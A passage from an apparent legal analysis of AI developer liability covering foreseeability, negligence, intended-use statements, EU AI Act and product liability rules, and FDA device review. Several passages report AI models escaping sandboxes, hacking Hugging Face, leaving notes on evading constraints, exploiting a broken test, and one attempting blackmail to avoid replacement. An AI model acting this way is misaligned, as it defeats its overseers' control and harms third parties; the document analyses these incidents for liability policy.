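A denial also becomes harder to defend once events have contradicted it. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, says that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim it did not know they were able to. Kajunju was discussing criminal law, but the argument suits negligence better, because a negligent developer need only have been in a position to know. The argument is weaker when the developer's model is much less capable than the one involved in the earlier incident. Still, a developer whose model card says the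 model "cannot" do something, even after a credible report to the contrary, will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Making it easier to prove foreseeability

Several scholars want courts to describe the harm fairly broadly. Abungu recounts two of their views. In discussing proximate cause, Gabriel Weil argues that a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch argues that negligence law can handle AI as long as the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user, and that the law needs refinements rather than an overhaul.

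Both positions fit how courts already handle breach, but under both, someone must still define the general risk or category. A developer's capability claims could help define it. If the developer wrote before release that users might break into networks with its agent, a court can use that category instead of inventing one after the harm. The category should be a minimum, so that a developer that warned only about attacks on banks does not escape liability for an attack on a hospital.

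Abungu thinks the more urgent problem arises earlier, when judges decide whether the developer owed a duty. In his example, an AI agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In a state such as New York, where by Abungu's account courts examine duty case by case, a judge could accept that argument and dismiss the lawsuit before a jury considers whether the developer tested its agent properly.

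Abungu would have these courts treat a broad category of harm as foreseeable, including any personal injury caused by an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Courts in states such as Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would have them do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. Oregon already presumes foreseeability at the duty stage and would not need to change. Juries in every state would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a developer that took reasonable care could still win.

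Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers chose to make AI systems unpredictable, so they should not benefit from the unpredictability. Developers could have used simpler methods that people can inspect, such as decision trees, but preferred more accurate models that nobody fully understands. Abungu overstates how much choice they had, since no decision tree can write software or hold a conversation. For a general-purpose model, the real choice was whether to build and release it at all. But that may be enough for Abungu's argument, since a company that releases a model it knows it can't fully predict has still chosen to expose other people to the risk.

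The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a different objection, that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful because people can't take precautions against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would remain at the later stages, and that easier access to a jury is valuable in itself.

Under Abungu's rule, a developer's claims would matter little at the duty stage, since the duty would exist whatever the developer had published. That might be an advantage, because a developer could no longer improve its chances of an early dismissal by staying silent. But the rule covers only personal injury, so it would not help a customer whose database was destroyed.

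### Making developers disprove it

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that courts should shift the burden of proof to developers, because ordinary people can't predict how an AI system will fail and the developers who could find out have little incentive to look. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and less predictable, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions have a significant chance of hurting people. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough analyses of how their models behave and might fail, having independent experts test the models on a representative sample of real uses, and letting outsiders check the data and code. They would also have to put a model through a new review before anyone used it for a different purpose.

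Part of Rane's case is that publishing such analyses would be a significant change. Rane states that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "do not publicly reveal any testing or behavioral analyses" of how their models could go wrong. That is incorrect, as some well-known system cards show:

- OpenAI's GPT-4 card (2023) printed examples of harmful answers that testers had obtained from an early version, and described the work of more than 50 outside experts.
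- OpenAI's card for its o1 model (2024) described a hacking test that had broken down. The model found a badly configured part of the surrounding system and used it to get the answer.
- Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported that, in a fictional office scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

Rane's requirements are stricter than current practice. Current tests mostly look for particular dangers and do not sample what users do. Developers also rarely publish enough data and code for outsiders to repeat the tests, and redactions can remove the most useful parts, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic. Rane's complaint would be accurate if it were narrowed to say that the published tests are selective and hard to check.

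Rane says that developers who investigate and disclose would be "more protected from litigation risk". But plaintiffs can also use a published failure as evidence, so a court applying these presumptions would have to decide how much disclosure should protect the developer. The court could sensibly let disclosure rebut the presumption that the behaviour was unpredictable, while still asking what the developer did about the failure.

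### Barring the defence of surprise

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, takes a more direct approach in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislators. The Act would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". California already bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but the Act would also bar the defence that it acted unexpectedly. The bill would attribute harmful outputs to the product whether or not anyone foresaw the specific output.

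This would not make developers liable for everything their models do. The injured person must still prove a defect under the state's existing law, and foreseeability comes back in several places:

- A developer is liable for a missing warning only if it "knew or should have known" of the risk.
- Courts must consider whether the developer's safety measures suited the model's foreseeable risks, and whether its testing suited the model's foreseeable uses.
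- A developer can escape liability if someone else altered the model in a way that was not reasonably foreseeable and the alteration caused the harm.

The developer of the coding agent could not defend itself by saying that it never expected the agent to take that particular action. Its published claims bear mainly on whether it had reason to expect that kind of danger, and it could have had reason to expect the danger even if the particular action surprised it. It could still argue that the design was reasonable given the risks that anyone could have identified.

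The bill's rule on records may matter more than its bar on claiming surprise. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years after releasing or deploying a model. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could infer that they would have counted against it. For example, if a model card says that a model "cannot" do something and the records of the tests behind that claim are missing, a jury could assume that the tests were poor. The bill would also have courts consider whether the developer documented any decision to release a model despite known risks. Such a document would be strong evidence that the developer foresaw the risk.

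### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how published claims and internal records prove different things. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

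On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "was also on notice of the risks". They relied on press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. According to the reports, monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests.

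The attorneys general did not cite any system card, although OpenAI's publications support part of their charge. In 2024, its o1 system card described a model that got around a broken hacking test by exploiting the system running the test. The episode stayed within OpenAI's test system. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it showed elements of power-seeking. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability as a precaution. Under its safety framework, that level includes models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

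Others had also foreseen the danger. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what happens when models become good enough to hack through the infrastructure around them. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than asked. A reasonable developer would pay attention to such an incident at a competitor.

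If a court described the harm as "a model under test uses its hacking skills outside the test", OpenAI would find it very hard to call the harm unforeseeable. It could argue that nobody knew about the flaw the models used, but finding a flaw was hardly surprising in a test of how well models exploit them.

Breach is a more open question. OpenAI's publications show that it knew its models could hack and sometimes took shortcuts, but not that it knew this test environment was insecure. If the press reports are right, the internal warning signs are more relevant to what it knew about the environment. Under Hand's formula, a court would compare the burden of checking the isolation and watching the test more closely with the expected harm from an escape, which was higher because the filters were off. OpenAI could reply that it was running the kind of safety test that Rane and the Institute want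 developers to run. That is a good reason not to punish the testing, but it does little to excuse running the test without adequate containment.

The day before OpenAI acknowledged its role in the intrusion, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Because OpenAI published this only after the intrusion, the escape counts as notice only if OpenAI knew about it beforehand. The attorneys general's demand that OpenAI preserve its records could therefore matter more than their accusation, since those records could show when OpenAI learned of the escape.

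Hugging Face would gain little from some of the proposed reforms. Nobody was physically hurt, so Abungu's category would not apply. One of the models was unreleased, so product liability might not cover it either.

### Recklessness and the Senate proposal

Congress may require plaintiffs to prove more than carelessness. On 29 September 2026, Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). By 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

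Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a serious risk that a person knows about or that is obvious. A developer's own warnings would matter more under a recklessness rule, because proving that it should have known of the risk might not be enough. Publishing statement C, for example, would supply much of the proof that the developer knew. A developer that had avoided looking for the ability would be harder to call reckless, which is a serious drawback of the proposal unless the bill also requires testing or treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

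Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at a hearing on 30 September to adopt strict liability for AI developers instead. Plaintiffs would then have much less need to show what the developer foresaw. Developers would also have less reason to fear writing down what they know, because leaving it unwritten would not protect them from liability.

Criminal law requires more than foreseeability. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current law for hacks like the one on Hugging Face. A developer's forecast that an agent might someday break into a network does not prove that the developer knew when the agent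 was doing so.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). With that power, the government could compare a developer's warnings with its precautions before anyone was hurt.

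## Whether a stated intended use can limit liability

A developer sued over an accident may reply that it offered its model for one purpose and somebody used it for another. General Motors made a similar argument in the 1960s, when people complained that its cars protected them badly in crashes. American courts first accepted the argument but later rejected it. They now generally expect manufacturers to design for uses they can reasonably foresee, so a stated intended use gives a developer little protection by itself.

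### Whether a car is meant to crash

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed and killed him. His widow argued that GM's X-shaped frame left the sides unprotected, and that GM should have put steel rails along them, as some competitors did.

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit voted two to one to uphold the dismissal of the plaintiff's claim. The majority held that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even though GM could foresee collisions. It reasoned that GM could also foresee people driving into water, but nobody thought it had to fit pontoons. The majority thought any requirement to make cars safer in crashes should come from legislators. It distinguished *Baxter*, in which a windshield had shattered,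 because Ford had promised that its glass would not shatter, while GM had promised nothing about side impacts.

Judge Kiley, who dissented, thought GM owed buyers reasonable protection against foreseeable accidents that a careful driver could not avoid. GM argued that collisions were not part of a car's purpose, but Kiley pointed to its advertisement for the 1959 Oldsmobile, which said the car's side rails gave "added protection against impacts on the body sides".

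Two years later, GM lost a similar case. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. The steering shaft was a single solid piece that ran from just ahead of the front tyres to the driver. The Eighth Circuit, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), called GM's view of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". The court reasoned that people use cars on crowded roads, so collisions are an inevitable part of normal use. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone.

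The court also quoted a GM safety engineer, who had written that two-car collisions were so important statistically "that car structure has to be evaluated under these conditions". GM's public statements thus helped to show that it had foreseen collisions, which it said were outside the car's purpose.

Under *Larsen*, a manufacturer must take reasonable care in designing a car, given what is technically possible, but it has no duty to build one that is crash-proof or "floats on water". It is liable only for the injuries that its design added to those the crash would have caused anyway, and it is still not liable for uses that are both unintended and unforeseeable. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the steering in GM's Corvair was badly designed.

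### Why *Larsen* prevailed

The Seventh Circuit abandoned its *Evans* rule in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977). Jessee Huff's truck had jackknifed in Indiana and hit an overpass support, and its fuel tank had ruptured and caught fire. He died of his burns. By the time the court ruled, most courts followed *Larsen*, including most that had first followed *Evans*. Indiana had also adopted strict liability for defective products as part of a wider expansion of consumer protection.

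*Larsen* also had the better argument. Under *Evans*, a manufacturer could ignore a known danger by describing its product's purpose narrowly, and almost any description of a purpose leaves out accidents, such as falling off a ladder. The *Evans* majority had a stronger argument when it said that legislators are better than juries at setting standards for a whole industry. But later in 1966 Congress passed a car safety law, which provided that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under judge-made law.

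Under a later federal appeals decision applying Iowa law, *540 F.2d 932*, manufacturers must make a product reasonably safe for any "foreseeably probable" use, even one they never intended. This includes foreseeable misuse, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Because the use must be probable, manufacturers need not design for every use that someone can imagine.

### Models that people use for almost anything

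Everyone in *Evans* and *Larsen* agreed that cars are for travelling, but *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic AI systems can be difficult to discern.

A developer that lists its model's uses as "writing, research and coding" excludes very little. Someone who asks about a medicine is doing research, and someone who builds a hacking tool is coding. If the developer adds that the model is not for medical advice, but the model answers medical questions as readily as any others, the disclaimer describes how the developer would prefer the model to be used rather than the product it sells.

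Developers also tend to know more about actual use than carmakers did. The court in *Larsen* relied on national accident statistics, whereas a developer that runs its model online can examine its own records. If 5% of 100 million daily conversations concern health, that is 5 million a day, and the developer can hardly call that use unforeseeable. A developer that lets people download its model has fewer records, but it can learn from how people use similar models.

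An exclusion is more convincing if the developer enforces it. If the model refuses medical questions and the developer closes the loopholes it finds, a user who still gets medical advice has probably had to work around these safeguards. The developer then has a better case that it could not have foreseen the method. Having taken precautions also helps it argue that it did not breach its duty of care, whether or not the misuse was foreseeable.

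### Statement A in three situations

Statement A on the imaginary system card gives the coding agent's intended use as maintaining a customer's own software under supervision. How much this protects the developer from liability depends on who used the agent, how they used it, and who suffered the loss.

Suppose an engineer is supervising the agent as it updates a shop's website, and it deletes the shop's orders. The customer used the agent exactly as statement A describes, so the developer can't rely on that statement to exclude liability for the loss. The developer may argue that the engineer should have stepped in, but that depends on whether anyone could have. If the agent deleted the orders two seconds after announcing its plan, the engineer had no time to stop it, and a condition that no customer can meet should not limit liability.

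Suppose another customer leaves the agent running overnight, and it deletes a database. If the developer's records show that nobody responds for hours during 30% of long jobs, unsupervised use is as foreseeable as a car crash, and under *Larsen* the developer should take reasonable precautions, such as automatic backups.

Statement A still helps the developer here, because the customer ignored a clear instruction. Most US states reduce compensation by the claimant's share of the blame. If a jury puts the loss at $100,000 and blames the customer for 40% of it, the developer pays $60,000. Contract law may help the developer more. A business that accepted terms requiring supervision may have agreed to bear the loss, and when a loss between businesses is purely financial, courts often let the contract decide who bears it. None of this applies to the patient who received penicillin after the agent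 deleted her allergy records, since she accepted no terms and did nothing careless.

**Deliberate criminal use.** A criminal uses the agent to attack a hospital. Statement A plainly excludes this use, but the criminal would ignore it. The older cases favour the developer. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (7th Cir. 1967), a man injured by a speeding driver argued that GM should not have built a car that could go so fast. The court held that GM had no duty to guard against such misuse. However, in *Huff*, the Seventh Circuit overruled *Schemel* to the extent that it relied on *Evans*.

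In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a more recent case about software, the plaintiffs blamed a crash on a feature that displayed users' speed on their photos, which they said encouraged a driver to go dangerously fast. The Supreme Court of Georgia ruled that manufacturers are not automatically exempt when a third party intentionally misuses a product. The test is whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable care in designing the product.

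On that approach, the hospital's case depends on what safeguards were available and on statement C, the forecast that users might discover that the agent can break into networks. Statement A adds almost nothing to the developer's defence, because the developer doesn't need it if the attack was unforeseeable and must show more than disapproval if it was foreseeable.

### Whether the law should let the statement bind

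The best argument for enforcing an intended-use statement is that users and deployers can plan around it. A clinic that reads statement A knows it must supervise the agent, buy insurance or choose another product. Unlike the developer, the clinic also knows its own staff and patients.

Enforcement could also keep prices down for careful customers. Suppose 990 customers supervise the agent, and each can be expected to cause $100 of claims a year. Another 10 are clinics that leave it unsupervised, at $50,000 each. If the developer answers for everything and can't tell its customers apart, it must recover an average of $599 from each:

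(990 × $100 + 10 × $50,000) ÷ 1,000 = $599

If statement A binds, the developer need recover only about $100 from each customer, and the clinics must plan for their own risks.

The objection is that this lets the developer write its own exemption. Adding the words "under supervision" would save it $500,000 a year without making the agent any safer, and it could still sell to the clinics. Every developer would have a reason to exclude its riskiest uses from the stated intended use, even popular ones. The clinics' patients, who bear the injuries, would never have seen the statement and so could not take it into account.

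Both arguments are sound, but they concern different people. A court could enforce the statement against a business that received it before buying, if the developer's advertising and design were consistent with it, but it should not reduce what an injured stranger can recover. The developer could pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the clinic. That would preserve most of the benefit of planning, though the developer would bear the loss if the clinic were insolvent.

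### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's stated purpose helps determine which safety rules apply. The Act's definitions, reproduced in springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, cover two ideas:

- A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements.
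- *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

An advertisement showing the coding agent working overnight would help define its purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, much as *Larsen* would require, although regulators enforce this duty.

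A statement of purpose has more effect at an earlier stage, when it helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. A coding agent offered only for software maintenance would normally fall outside the list.

Suppose a company uses the agent to rank job applicants. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, someone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The company, until then a deployer, would take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

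The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* reproduces this exception. A single sentence stating that restriction can therefore excuse a developer from handing over its documentation, though the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models still apply.

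These rules work best when the original purpose was narrow. If a developer sells an assistant for "any office task", a company that uses it to rank job applicants can argue that it hasn't changed the purpose, because ranking applicants is an office task.

AI inside a regulated product, such as a machine, can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Amendments in July 2026 gave providers' intentions more weight in the recitals, or explanatory notes, but less in the definition of a safety component. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) let the provider determine whether a system's purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to safety, so a provider might describe its system as a convenience feature. But the definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also includes components whose failure endangers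 people or property, whatever their purpose.

The same amendments ban certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A system can fall under the ban even if its provider never intended it to produce such material. It is enough that such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and that the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

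The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, which were to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time. Until the postponed rules apply, Article 25 poses little legal risk to companies that repurpose an AI system, because it is one of those rules.

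### The EU's new product liability rules

People injured by defective products in Europe will soon have a stronger route to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took every care. It covers products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original wording left out 9 December itself, which a correction in May 2026 fixed. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

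The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, which settles a question that US courts have left open. But its recitals exclude mere information, so a chatbot developer might still argue, as in *Garcia*, that the legal claim is really about words.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including these three:

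- **Presentation.** The way a company describes its product affects how much safety people can expect. Claims can raise that expectation, but warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing "all conceivable side effects".
- **Reasonably foreseeable use.** This includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Terms that forbid children to use a chatbot would not settle the matter if the developer could expect them to use it anyway.
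- **Continued learning.** Courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that results. A developer whose model stays fixed after release may argue that this passage concerns only products that keep learning.

Statement A would therefore do little to limit liability under the directive. A developer also cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract. The injured person's own fault may reduce compensation, but a third party's contribution to the harm does not.

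That last rule helps the injured person only if the product was defective. If a criminal hijacks a clinic's coding agent through a security flaw and a patient is harmed, the developer can't escape liability by blaming the criminal. If the criminal instead subscribes to the agent and uses it to cause the harm, the patient must first show that an agent capable of this is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes what may result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which favours the developer.

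The directive also excludes many losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The patient with the missing allergy records could claim, but the clinic could not for the deleted records, nor could the hospital for the attack on its network. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, whose terms leave customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

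### Proving the defect

The patient must prove that the agent was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. She can ask the court for help at several points.

The claimant first presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records showing that the allergy entry disappeared during the agent's work. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical material in a form she can understand. She would naturally ask for the test results behind a system card.

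The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm.

If the agent's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even with disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the agent works. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, so good testing records would help it too.

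### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The directive has its own version of the defence that a harm was unforeseeable, called the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the manufacturer knew.

Suppose the agent destroys data in 1 in 500 tasks. A developer that ran 300 tests would have had a 55% chance of seeing no losses (0.998^300), so it might honestly believe that the agent was safe. But a tester who ran 1,500 would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.998^1,500), so the defect was discoverable and the defence should fail. The defence might succeed for a flaw that appears only in circumstances no known test could reproduce. The case is harder when researchers know that models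 sometimes fail in a certain way but have no method for finding the failure in a particular model.

The defence may also weaken over time. A product remains within a manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it, and the defence also depends on what is known during that period. If researchers publish, six months after release, a way to find the flaw, a developer that can still update the agent would probably lose the defence for later injuries. The developer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

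A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the developer's control, then offers it to others or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer and may become liable for it. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the hazard and the original manufacturer did not foresee the change in performance, purpose or type in its risk assessment. A developer that foresaw people retraining its agent for hospital work may therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to the company that retrained it, which gives developers an awkward incentive not to anticipate such changes.

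Member states can deny manufacturers the development-risk defence. They may keep existing rules that do this if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and not all will be on time. Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until a state has adopted it. If Austria is late, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and injured people might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

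In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. Companies cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test.

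## How medical device law treats intended use and performance claims

Under US medical device law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence a company must provide based on the company's claims about what its device is for and how well it works. The company may then market the device only for the uses the FDA has authorised. If the device later injures someone, the depth of the FDA's review helps determine whether that person can sue.

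One example of how this works for AI is IDx-DR, a tool that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

### From a claim to a risk class

IDx asked for a narrow use for its device, IDx-DR. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, health care providers may use the device to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. They must take the pictures with one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

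A device's intended use largely determines its risk class. FDA regulations (eCFR, *Diagnostic Devices*) put eye charts in Class I, the lowest, and retinal diagnostic software in Class II. Class III, the highest, includes pacemakers. IDx-DR had no close predecessor, so the FDA reviewed it through De Novo, a route for new devices of low to moderate risk, and wrote a rule for it and similar products.

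That rule requires clinical tests of the software under the conditions in which people will use it. The maker must report sensitivity (the share of sick people the test detects), specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and the statistical uncertainty of each figure. The label must summarise the results, describe the patients and warn against screening for other diseases.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the main test of IDx-DR. Ordinary clinic staff with four hours' training photographed 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff founded IDx, the software's maker, but specialists at an outside reading centre decided who had the disease without seeing its results. Among the 819 people with usable results, IDx-DR correctly identified 173 of the 198 with the disease and 556 of the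 621 without it. After adjusting for the extra people recruited with poorly controlled diabetes, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%.

The company had discussed its targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA beforehand, so it could not choose a flattering threshold afterwards. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. A nearly identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images. A clinic that saw only the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in 100, whereas the trial suggests about 13.

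### Inferring intended use from conduct

The FDA determines a product's intended use from the company's "objective intent", not just from the label. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the agency can infer that intent from the company's statements, including advertisements and conversations, from the product's design, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

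Some commenters wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims when determining a product's intended use. The agency refused in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2021), because companies could then hide their true intent by saying nothing or by making false claims. It cited a case in which a federal appeals court treated cocaine substitutes as drugs even though the sellers had labelled them "incense" and "not for drug use". In another case, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert. The judge thought the lack of any label might strengthen the case against them, because buyers could learn all they needed to know from the setting.

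These cases involved drugs, but the FDA applies the same approach to devices. A developer that writes "not for medical use" in its terms, then tunes its chatbot to diagnose rashes and markets it to skin clinics, would have trouble relying on that disclaimer.

Doctors may generally use an authorised device for a purpose the FDA hasn't authorised, which is known as off-label use, but the company may not market it for that purpose. An older version of the regulation, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, seemed to make a company responsible for off-label use that it merely knew about. Under the 2021 version, the FDA can't prove intent solely by showing that a company knew health care providers were using its authorised device off-label, but it can consider that knowledge alongside other evidence. Medical device law is more lenient here than the product liability cases that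 followed *Larsen*, in which a manufacturer must usually design for the uses it knows about.

In *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021), the law firm Sidley Austin objected that the new rule replaced a standard based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless concept". Other critics argued that using a company's truthful statements against it violates the constitutional right to free speech. The FDA replied that it uses speech as evidence of intent, which courts have long allowed. AI developers might raise both objections to any law that attached new duties to their capability claims.

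### Approving updates in advance

Reviewing one version of a device is of limited use if the maker keeps changing the software. The company behind IDx-DR locked the algorithm before the trial and gave the FDA a protocol that defined how large a later change had to be to require another review.

Congress went further in 2022 by creating predetermined change control plans. A maker can describe future changes in such a plan when it first applies, and it then doesn't need another authorisation for each change the plan covers. For a device that the FDA clears because it resembles an existing one, U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires the device to remain safe and effective without the changes and to remain substantially equivalent to the earlier device.

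The FDA's guidance for AI recommends that a predetermined change control plan describe the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

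Suppose a maker plans to retrain its retinal software for a second camera and promises to release the update only if its sensitivity is at least 85% on a fixed set of 2,000 patients. The maker can release the update if it meets that threshold, but otherwise must keep the old version or return to the FDA. Adding glaucoma detection would be a new use, so it would require a new application however well the software performed.

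A change control plan therefore contains much of what makes a capability claim testable, including the version, the measure and the threshold. But it covers only changes the developer intends to make. It would not cover statement C on the imaginary system card, the forecast that users might discover that the coding agent can break into networks, because nobody planned that ability.

### When FDA review blocks a lawsuit

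A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury verdict can count as such a requirement, because it makes the maker liable for not using a different design or label. Lawyers call this bar "preemption," and its extent depends mostly on which review the device went through.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had examined whether the pacemaker was equivalent, not whether its design was safe. The court also held that states may award damages when a maker breaks a state-law duty that matches a federal one.

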